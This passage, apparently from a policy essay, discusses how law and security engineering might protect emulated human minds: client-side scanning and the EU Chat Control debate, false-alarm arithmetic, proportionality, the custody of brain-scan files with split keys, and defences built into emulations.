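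Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, object that the same encrypted data can mean different things under different keys. In the toy scheme above, 3,741 stands for 4 if the key is 101, but for 33 if the key is 103. One encrypted run could therefore represent a woman answering a question under one key and the same woman watching a cat under another. Nothing in the computation would determine which experience it produced, so Wegloop and Vach conclude that no computer simulation can produce a particular experience. They consider the reply that both experiences occur, but think it would imply that ordinary physical processes contain countless minds. Their example uses a simplified scheme that they admit is not secure. If the argument works, it also counts against unencrypted emulations, and there would be no one for the assumed law to protect.

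Vanessa Kosoy reaches a narrower conclusion in a comment on Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. In her theory, a program is running only if the physical world would have been different if the program had produced a different output, judged by what the emulated person knows. A woman emulated under encryption who doesn't have the key can't predict how her choices would change the encrypted data, so she should expect no experiences. If she knew the key, she might have them. A court that accepted this theory would have to find that an operator could make torture harmless by keeping the key from his victim, which seems a strong reason to doubt the theory.

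Aaronson explores the idea that a conscious system must keep turning microscopic events into permanent records, though he doesn't claim to know this is right. If it is, most digital emulations would not be conscious, encrypted or not, because they can be copied exactly and rewound. He wonders whether rewinding a computation could "untorture" its victim. But if the victim did suffer, restoring an earlier copy would erase her memory of the suffering but would not undo it.

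If an emulated person is conscious, wronging her is just as serious when nobody can detect her. Her being hidden mainly affects what anyone can do for her. If the operator had destroyed the key before police seized the machine, they could not ask her what she wanted or move her somewhere better. They could only let the program run, or stop it and keep a file that nobody could open. Some schemes use separate keys for encrypting and decrypting, so an operator who had destroyed the decryption key could still send her things to see and hear, but would never learn how she responded. A legislature could make it a crime to destroy the only key to an emulated person, and prosecutors could prove that crime without decrypting the emulation.

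## What scanning for prohibited runs would cost in privacy

Police have complained for years that encryption hides evidence they have legal authority to see. James Comey, then director of the FBI, popularized the phrase "going dark" for this problem in a 2014 speech. For example, police take a warrant to a messaging company, which replies that it cannot read the messages because only its customers' phones have the keys. A hosting company whose customer runs an emulation in a protected area would likewise have to say that it cannot read the customer's data.

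The complaint is easy to exaggerate. Police can now get location records, payment data and the contents of seized phones, and they found the concealed servers described earlier mostly through operators' mistakes and money trails. But the complaint is stronger in the case of an abuser who works alone at home, because he may leave few traces of this kind.

Companies could keep spare keys for the police, but anyone who stole the keys could read everything. Client-side scanning doesn't change the encryption. A program on the user's device checks content before encryption or after decryption and reports anything illegal.

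### Apple's 2021 design

The Apple system mentioned earlier, which the company announced in August 2021, would have looked for known child abuse images among the photos that American customers uploaded to its iCloud service. It would have worked like this:

1. Apple collects perceptual hashes of known images from child-protection organisations in at least two countries and keeps only those that appear on more than one list. It puts the result on every iPhone in a scrambled form that the owner can't read.
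2. When someone uploads a photo, the phone computes the photo's hash and compares it with the scrambled list. The phone itself does not learn whether there was a match.
3. The phone attaches an encrypted "voucher" to the photo, containing the result and a low-resolution copy.
4. Apple can open the vouchers of matching photos only once an account has about 30 of them. Each one contains a fragment of the key, and fewer fragments are useless.
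5. An employee then looks at the low-resolution copies. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC.

Apple estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one in a trillion accounts per year. Within weeks, programmers had extracted the hashing method from the iPhone's software and made pairs of unrelated pictures with the same hash. Human reviewers would probably have caught these false matches. The more damaging criticism was that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as protest posters. Apple promised to refuse, but critics doubted that it could disobey a law in a country where it wanted to keep selling phones.

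Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also began offering customers end-to-end encryption for their stored photos. It later said that scanning everyone's private data would give thieves new ways to steal it. It also said that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, as critics had argued from the start.

### The dispute among experts

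Fourteen security researchers made the fullest case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They argue that it amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to the summary in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A company that scans its own servers examines what people have chosen to hand over, whereas a scanner on someone's phone can reach everything they keep on it, even if nobody suspects them of anything.

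Abelson and colleagues also point out that users can't inspect the list, because publishing it would help offenders evade it. Users therefore have to trust that it contains only what the authorities say. Changing the target takes only an update, so once the scanner is on every phone, only the law stops a government from searching for something else. The scanner is also another program hackers can attack, and determined offenders can alter their pictures or use a different app.

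The best-known reply is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), which Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson wrote in a personal capacity while they were senior technical officials in British intelligence. They think general arguments about encryption are unproductive, and that people should examine each type of abuse and each remedy separately. For example, detecting known images that offenders share is a different problem from stopping an adult from grooming a child, where a program on the child's phone might give a warning. They found no reason client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations. Child-protection groups in several countries could jointly control the list of images to match, and outsiders could verify that every phone had the same list. They also insist that doing nothing harms people, because encryption ends checks that companies now carry out on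 their servers.

Organisations that use image-scanning technology support it. The Internet Watch Foundation considers the matching of known child sexual abuse images effective and respectful of privacy. Some worry that someone could frame an innocent person with a doctored picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* compares this to false calls to the fire brigade, which nobody treats as a reason to abolish fire brigades.

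Joint control of the list would make it hard for one government to add a picture secretly, but it would not stop a parliament from openly ordering an addition. Levy and Robinson answer this objection least well.

### The European negotiations

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, that would have obliged companies to search for child sexual abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament and later the member states rejected client-side scanning. All three have been negotiating a permanent law since December 2025.

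A temporary EU law that let companies scan messages voluntarily lapsed in April 2026. The European Parliament had refused to extend it, by 311 votes to 228 (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*), despite Europol's warning that investigations would slow down sharply. In July the member states brought the law back. More members of Parliament voted to reject it than to keep it, 314 to 276, but rejection at that stage needed an absolute majority of 361. A proposal to limit scanning to suspects identified by a court also got more votes for than against, 322 to 255, but failed for the same reason. The last two counts come from Patrick Breyer, a former member who campaigns against scanning, as quoted in later updates to Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*.

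The revived law is valid until 3 April 2028. Its text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. Before a company reports a picture that is not already on a list, a person must confirm that it shows abuse. Companies must also publish their error rates every year.

The permanent law is unsettled. Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) reported in June a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content. A Council of the EU note from the same month, *Regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), describes a slightly weaker arrangement in which the law formally covers encrypted messages but companies have no duty to decrypt them or create access to them.

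At least nine governments want to let companies search unencrypted messages for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, only of particular users, and only with a judge's approval. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that the presidency of the Council, which negotiates for the governments, has conceded that it has no mandate to accept orders for such searches of private messages. Meister adds that the Council's own lawyers consider it unlawful to scan private communications without suspicion.

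In late November Ireland, which holds the EU Council presidency, proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association fears this would let companies introduce client-side scanning after all. Ambassadors of the member states discussed the rules on 2 December, and the negotiators are due to meet on 8 December 2026. If they fail to agree, the temporary law continues until April 2028.

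### From messages to computation

The European argument over known and new images has a close parallel for emulations. Looking for stolen registered scan files is like looking for known images, while recognising a captive who is on no list is like looking for new ones. The second kind of search is more important for rescuing people but much more prone to error.

A scanner for prohibited runs could be part of a computer's operating system or its chips, and would examine large programs when they started and at intervals while they ran. This would be more intrusive than checking photos on their way to iCloud or messages sent to another person. If the scanner had to recognise a disguised mind in any file or calculation, it would need access to diaries, medical records and abandoned drafts that their owner never meant to show anyone.

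Scanning would also fail against many of the people it was meant to catch. Levy and Robinson wrote about commodity platforms, mass-market services whose users run the software as supplied, but someone with a private server can install an operating system without a scanner. To reach that person, a state would need scanners built irremovably into the chips of everyone's computers. Abelson and colleagues' objection would then apply more strongly than it did to phones, since a chip that can block an emulation could presumably also be updated to block an encryption program or a banned newspaper's website.

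In a commercial data centre, the host can instead require attestation that approved software is running, which reveals much less than scanning does. The case for general scanning is therefore weakest where officials have other tools such as this. Scanning is also least reliable in the places where officials have no alternative to it.

### A thousand false alarms

Scanning also produces errors in proportion to the number of innocent people it covers. Breyer's *'Danger to Democracy'* reports that more than 500 scientists warned in September 2025 that existing detectors would make too many mistakes among hundreds of millions of users. Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) reports that nearly 600 signed a new letter against indiscriminate scanning before the ambassadors met in December.

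Suppose a scanner checks a million computing workloads, of which ten are prohibited runs. It detects 99% of prohibited runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else, which would be an excellent performance. Then

true finds = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Investigators get about 1,010 alarms, and roughly one in a hundred is real. The share of prohibited runs among all workloads, which statisticians call the base rate, is so low that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one workload in 100,000.

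The false alarms would also delay rescues. If investigators can resolve ten alarms a day, they need 101 days to clear the list, and a captive whose alarm is in the middle waits about 50. If she is running at 100 times normal speed, she would experience that wait as almost 14 years.

As with codes for minds, a second test would remove most of the errors only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If 10,000 emulated people lived lawfully among the million workloads, even a scanner that detected emulations perfectly would flag all of them along with the ten captives. Investigators would still have to rely on records of consent to tell them apart.

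### Scanning, warrants and random inspection

The table below compares scanning with two older methods, using the same million workloads. With random inspection, officials open a small random share of the workloads each year. With targeted warrants, they open a workload only after showing a judge a reason to suspect it. In the invented example used for warrants, police have leads on 20 workloads, and four of the leads are right. The table also assumes that officials who open a workload always recognise a prohibited run.

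| Method | Prohibited runs found | Workloads checked by machine | Workloads examined by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scanning | 9.9 of 10 | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |
| Random inspection of 1% | 0.1 of 10 | none | 10,000 |
| Warrants based on 20 leads | 4 of 10 | none | 20 |

General scanning looks better here than its critics might expect. It finds almost everyone, and people examine only a tenth as many workloads as under random inspection. European law does not accept the argument that an automated scan of the other 999,000 harms nobody. In the temporary law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU acknowledge that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, including those it never flags. The table also leaves out what somebody could do with a scanner on a million machines after a change of government, and it assumes a detection rate that nobody has come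 close to showing for captive emulations.

Random inspection does badly because prohibited runs are so rare. If officials inspected 1% of machines a year, they would find one prohibited run every ten years on average, and an operator who ran one continuously for ten years would have a 90% chance of escaping detection. Random inspection can still catch people who leave no clues, provided officials know that the machine exists. It would be far more useful at data centres with thousands of accelerators, because there are few enough such centres for inspectors to visit each one often.

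Warrants expose by far the fewest people, but they depend on leads, and someone who holds an emulation captive alone may never leave any. Leads also make any later scanning more accurate. Suppose police scan only 1,000 workloads, all belonging to customers of a dealer in stolen scan files, and ten of these are prohibited. The scanner from the earlier calculation would find about ten prohibited runs and raise one false alarm. The targeted orders that Parliament demanded therefore have a practical advantage as well as a legal one.

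### The emulated person's own privacy

Police who search a flat to rescue someone may see her letters, but if they search the computer on which she is running, they may have access to her whole mind, including her memories of other people. Nobody can yet read a memory from a brain's wiring, but an emulation would store the complete state of a brain in a form that investigators could copy and study for as long as they liked. They could also start a copy of her, question it, and start again from the same moment if they did not like the answers, which is impossible with any other witness.

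Scanning would therefore invade emulated people's privacy far more than anyone else's. A scanner that looked inside every program might see other people's bank records and holiday photos, but it would examine an emulated person's thoughts. Officials' software might do this every day to a woman living lawfully in a data centre, for her own protection. She might reasonably regard it as one of the abuses the law was supposed to prevent.

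Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which would report only whether a crime was taking place and then forget the rest, would help the computer's owner more than the emulation running on it. The inspector would still have read her mind, and she would have to trust that it had forgotten what it saw. The temporary EU law is a better model, because it lets software scan the text of messages for patterns that point to abuse but requires that the software be unable to work out what the messages are about. An inspector could similarly be restricted to facts about the emulation's situation, such as whether her line to the authorities works and whether the program pauses when she asks, and have no access to her memories.

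If those checks raise a suspicion, inspectors should next talk to the emulated woman. Police who visit a home after a report of domestic abuse try to speak to the victim alone, and they do not begin by reading her diary. Inspectors would need to cut the operator off from the conversation, and they might have to move her to another machine so that she could be sure they had. They could then ask whether she wanted them to look at anything else. They would need her consent for each use separately, since she might agree to let them confirm an injury but not want them to look through her memories of her marriage.

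This procedure fails if the captor has altered her so that she sincerely says she is content. Police normally have to leave when any other adult says she is fine, but here they might have to compare her with the original scan file against her wishes, which would expose both versions of her to strangers. A judge could allow this when other evidence suggests tampering, but a general power to overrule emulated people's answers would leave them with no privacy whenever an official thought their lives looked unpleasant.

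There should also be a limit on what the state may do with what it learns. If inspectors could use an emulated person's memories to prosecute her or her friends, emulated people would be afraid to call for help. The preamble to the temporary EU law makes a related point, that child victims need confidential communications to reach a trusted adult or a lawyer. A captive's best chance of rescue may be a message that her captor cannot read, and weaker encryption would reduce that chance.

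### How much severity can justify

Courts in Europe and many other countries judge such measures by a proportionality test. The EU's version, in Article 52 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, requires any limit on privacy to have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. The limit must pursue a legitimate aim and help achieve it. It must also be necessary, so it fails if something less intrusive would work as well. The benefit must be in proportion to the intrusion.

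The severity of the wrong matters mainly in the last step, where torture can justify an intrusion that fraud cannot. It can also determine whether an intrusion may be considered at all. Indian rules, for instance, let courts and certain officials order a large messaging company to identify the first sender of a message, but only for serious offences. Even then, they cannot issue the order if less intrusive means would work, so a serious offence must still meet the test of necessity.

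One objection is that for emulated minds the last step would always favor scanning. Ten captives running at 100 times normal speed experience 1,000 years of torture in a year, or about 526 million minutes. Suppose that having a scanner on one's computer for a year is as bad as one minute of that torture. Then stopping one such site would justify scanning 500 million people, and even a 1% chance that the site existed would justify scanning five million. On this reasoning, a government could install almost any surveillance by describing a terrible enough crime, without ever having to show that anyone was committing it.

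Only suffering that the scanner would prevent should count in its favour. Ten runs at that speed would need around 2.5 million of today's accelerators, and officials could find a site of that size from its electricity use without scanning anyone's home. A home computer that could run one emulation at normal speed would add one year of captivity per calendar year. At the same rate of exchange between privacy and suffering, scanning 450 million people, roughly the population of the EU, would have to end more than 850 such runs a year to be worthwhile, and it would end none if the operators removed the scanner.

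But this reply depends on the numbers, and faster home computers would change them. The requirement to leave the essence of the right intact applies whatever the numbers are. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Such a law fails however serious the crimes it targets. Lawyers dispute whether automated scanning by private companies amounts to the same thing. Rudl reports that Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator in Parliament, expects any text that permits mass surveillance to fail in court.

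If a fixed limit like this stops a state from scanning every home computer, some emulated people will remain captive. Someone who cares only about total suffering may find that indefensible. The best reason to accept the limit is that the scanner would also endanger emulated people. A government that could look inside every computation could find every emulated mind in the country, including those hiding from it, and the next government might not think they had any rights.

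## Guarding brain scans before a copy escapes

A state that isn't allowed to search every home computer can still try to keep scan files away from people who would misuse them. An abuser needs a scan file before he can run an emulation, and someone has to make that file by scanning a brain.

### What it takes to scan a brain

A state could license the few places equipped to scan a human brain, since scanning takes a well-preserved brain, rare microscopes and trained staff. Computers are harder to control because anyone can buy one without attracting attention.

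In 2026 Aurelia Song and colleagues preserved pig brains well enough to trace neurons through electron microscope images, though they recovered no activity or memory (Future Timeline, 2026). Brains decay quickly, and the company developing the method says preservation must start within twelve minutes of death. It therefore has to plan each human preservation in advance, together with a medically assisted death. Doctors already record such deaths, and they could also record whether the person had agreed to a scan and to how many runs.

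Storage can take much longer. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* describes how to keep a chemically fixed brain below freezing. Antifreeze first has to soak all the way through, which takes about ten months for a human brain. Tissue that the researchers froze too early showed what looked like damage from ice crystals. The long soak would give an inspector time to ask whose brain it was.

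Zanichelli and colleagues report that only a handful of facilities have several of the fast electron microscopes needed to scan brains. An advanced instrument costs between $500,000 and $10 million to set up. Twenty of the fastest would take about four years to image a mouse brain, and a human brain has some 2,400 times the volume. At $100 per neuron, the cost in recent zebrafish projects, reconstructing 86 billion human neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, which nobody could spend in secret. Slicing destroys the brain, so each one yields only one scan. Inspectors could therefore compare the number of brains delivered to a site with the number of scan files it had made.

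These obstacles will probably shrink. The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen about 165-fold since the first roundworm map, and two more falls of that size would bring the cost of mapping a human brain down to around $300 million. Expansion microscopy could also make it possible to scan brains with ordinary equipment. It swells tissue in a water-absorbing gel until a standard light microscope can resolve single synapses. One team imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain this way in 6.5 hours. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take about 90,000 microscopes ten years, so the method doesn't yet help anyone hide a scan. But a licensing office would find light microscopes much harder to track than a few expensive electron microscopes.

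Scanning a brain in ten years would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes. That number would have to halve about 15 times to reach one, whereas the computer needed to run an emulation requires eleven halvings. Nobody knows whether both requirements will shrink equally fast, but if they did, people could run an emulation at home years before they could make one there. During those years nearly every hidden run would depend on a file from a large, known site, so guarding these sites would do the most good.

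### Whether computers can keep a secret

Guarding files is worthwhile only if custodians can keep thieves out of their computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the overall danger of emulation seems to depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can stop others from using their processors. If processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, presumably because whoever broke into the most machines could run the most minds.

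Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing the research and software makes emulation safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They find some reasons to think that security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open research and free software.

They don't propose publishing anybody's scan, but open software would still affect how secure the scans are. A stolen file is useless without a program to run it, so keeping the software secret would add some protection. That protection would be weak, because a company with thousands of customers could hardly keep its program secret for decades. Outsiders also couldn't check a secret program for flaws, or for ways of silencing the person it runs. Open software therefore looks better for emulated people, as long as the scan files stay private.

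Peter Eckersley was less confident about existing machines a year later. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he sided with researchers who think engineers will have to rebuild hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. Chips leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions. Computers also contain many smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s. If he was right, the condition for openness did not hold in 2015, but it could hold once hardware is rebuilt.

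Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This is less reassuring for the people scanned first, because a thief could keep a stolen file until running it became practical. Few thieves could run it while an emulation needs thousands of accelerators, but one machine might be enough 14 to 33 years later.

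AI has since strengthened both attackers and defenders. By late 2026 the best systems could find unknown software flaws and break into realistic test networks without human help, so an attacker no longer needs a team of specialists. A participant in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum discussion of the paper, had worried that if highly competent AI came before emulation, it could probably hack or enslave an emulated person fairly easily.

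Custodians can use the same AI systems to search their own software first. But *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* makes the usual argument that attackers have the advantage, because an attacker often needs only one flaw while a defender has to anticipate all of them. It recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. AI may help defenders most here, because it can now write long proofs that a computer checks. A custodian's program could also be quite small, since it only has to store a file and control who opens it. However, a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and it would not stop a technician from taking a bribe.

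AI probably favours attackers against the large, untidy systems that hospitals and companies run today, but the outcome is much less certain against a small system built to guard one thing. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition might therefore hold for stored files long before it holds for computers in general.

### Locks and logs

A thief could do little with the raw microscope images of a human brain because they would take up too much space. Zanichelli and colleagues cite software that compresses such images up to 128-fold, but they would still fill about 16 exabytes. The finished model would be a 100-terabyte file, which could be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in less than a day. An insider could also copy it over a year at only 25 megabits per second, a speed many home broadband lines can reach. The strictest controls should therefore begin when the images are turned into a working model.

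A custodian could encrypt the file and split the key among several offices. Suppose the key is the number 7. The custodian draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The first office gets the line's height after one step (10), the second its height after two (13), and the third its height after three (16). Any two offices can reconstruct the line and follow it back to 7. One office can't, because a line through its single point could start at any number. Real systems use far larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic that makes every key equally likely to someone with only one point.

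If each office had a 1% chance per year of losing its share to a thief, and the thefts were independent, the chance of a thief getting at least two shares in the same year would be

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. But the thefts might not be independent if all the offices used the same software. Eckersley notes that a heavily protected uniform system can be very hard to break into, but that one successful attack then works everywhere. He regards it as an open question whether variety is really safer.

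The table compares split keys with three other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed scanning sites | Scans without a record of consent | A site under its own government's protection |
| Split keys | One corrupt official, or a thief with only the encrypted file | Officials who conspire, or theft during a run |
| Storage off the network | Remote break-ins | An employee who walks out with a drive |
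| Logged starts | Secret extra runs at the licensed site | Runs of a stolen copy elsewhere |

An emulated person is most exposed while she is running, because the processor has to work on her unencrypted state. Confidential computing reduces this risk. Offline storage can protect only her backups, because she runs nearly all the time and wants to talk to people outside.

For someone not yet scanned, the safest store may be the preserved brain itself. Nobody can copy it over a network or run it, and a theft would be noticeable because the container would be empty. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation, mentions the fear of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone hostile, and adds that this might be more worrying for those who believe the emulation would be them. They could agree to preservation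 but forbid a scan until scans could be better protected, though they would have to rely on strangers to respect that decision decades after their death.

### Lessons from nuclear accounting

States have long experience of guarding nuclear material, another thing that a few people must handle and nobody may take home. Operators and inspectors keep a balance, much as a shop does with its stock:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

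Measured stocks of nuclear material rarely match the records exactly, because measurements are imprecise and some material ends up in pipes and waste. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had a shortfall of about 206 kilograms of plutonium, built up over 25 years, which officials blamed mainly on measurement error and waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

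A thief can exploit that uncertainty. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He took a little at a time and stayed within the losses the plant's books allowed for. Nobody at the plant noticed, and police caught him by chance when they arrested some acquaintances of his for another theft. Since 1993 the Agency has recorded more than 4,000 cases of nuclear or other radioactive material outside proper control, though most had no known link to trafficking.

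The system has worked well enough that no group outside a government is known to have built a nuclear bomb. But the physical properties of the material help. A bomb takes kilograms of it, detectors can pick up its radiation, and any theft leaves less behind. Once police recovered Smirnov's uranium, nobody else could use it.

Someone who copies a scan file needs only one copy and leaves the original untouched, so a stock count would show nothing missing. Custodians would have to account for every time anyone opened the file, though they could count physical brains much as inspectors count uranium.

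### Defences inside the emulation

If custody fails, defences built into the file might still prevent misuse. The participant in the 2011 discussion who suggested emulations that nobody could copy or coerce added that their defences would probably have to be heavily disguised in the source code, because whoever controls the machine can read and change everything in its memory. For example, a captor can look for the switch that lets an emulated woman turn off her own pain and disconnect it, or delete the instruction that prevents her software from running twice.

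The article in IEET's *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* suggests protecting an upload with strong encryption, "a remote location-finder" and a function that erases it after a theft. The location-finder can't send its position from an offline computer. A thief could copy the upload before the erasure began and remove the erasing function from the copy. A false alarm might also trigger the erasure and kill the owner.

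Dragonsphere Report mentions physically uncloneable functions, which use tiny manufacturing differences to give each chip a response that no other chip can reproduce. A file that needed this response as its key would open only on that chip. This would stop a thief who took only the file, but not one who also took the chip. If the chip broke, nobody could restart the emulated person.

The most careful proposal comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, describes how an emulated person might keep control even if an enemy had her code:

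1. A programmer writes a simple virtual home, where she controls what she perceives and can pause herself or ignore messages from outside.
2. The programmer combines her and the home into one program and obfuscates it. The program still works, but nobody can understand its inner workings or usefully edit them.
3. She distributes this version and destroys every unprotected copy.

The obfuscation method Christiano has in mind slows a program down by a factor of about ten billion. A computer that could otherwise run an emulated mind in real time would take more than 300 years to give it one second of experience. Christiano thinks the slowdown could eventually fall to a factor of two, but he also finds 10,000 plausible.

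Even a perfect home would not stop a captor from rewinding the emulated person inside it. He could save her state, try a billion different messages, and keep the one that persuaded her to give up her secrets. Christiano proposes a small tamper-resistant chip that numbers and signs each message. She would accept only signed messages, and the chip would never sign two different messages with the same number, so she would have a single history.

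This could also hinder her rescuers. One commenter pointed out that a backup would run only if given exactly the messages she had received since it was made. A captor could therefore make her backups useless by discarding those messages. Another objection is that a woman who retreats into her home and ignores her captor is in solitary confinement. Someone in the same discussion replied that a captor who can get nothing out of her would have no reason to run her. That seems right for someone who wants her labour or her passwords, but a sadist might be satisfied with her isolation.

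All this depends on destroying the unprotected copies. A thief who already had one could ignore the protected version altogether.

### After one leak

The IEET article compares uploads to money, which people trust banks to keep safe in electronic form even though banks sometimes fail. But a bank can cancel a stolen card and refund the customer, whereas nobody can cancel a stolen scan file, and the person it came from can't change her memories like a password. Deleting the original would not affect the thief's copy. A custodian who discovers a leak can warn her and add her to the register of missing minds, which might help police recognise her later.

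Because a leak is permanent, even a small annual risk becomes serious over a long life. If a custodian has a 0.1% chance of leaking a file each year, the chance that it leaks within a century is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Three independent custodians, each with a complete readable copy, would raise this risk to about 26%. But if there were only one copy, a single fire could destroy it. Extra copies therefore reduce the chance of her accidental death but increase the chance of her captivity. Encrypting the copies and splitting the key among three offices improves this tradeoff, but if two of the offices lost their shares, no one could ever wake her.

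Guarding scans also doesn't protect people who are reconstructed without one. A company could train a model on a man's letters, messages and recordings, which would produce a simulation of him rather than an emulation. An emulated person who worked for the public would leave a much richer record. A commenter on Christiano's proposal warned that an attacker who could talk to her and store her answers might train an imitation of her, even if her file never left secure storage.

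The imitation would probably not be her, but if it could suffer, it would still be somebody. Scanning licences and split keys could not have stopped anyone from making it. To protect it, a legislature would have to ban the cruelty however the program was made, and the police would again have to find the computer.
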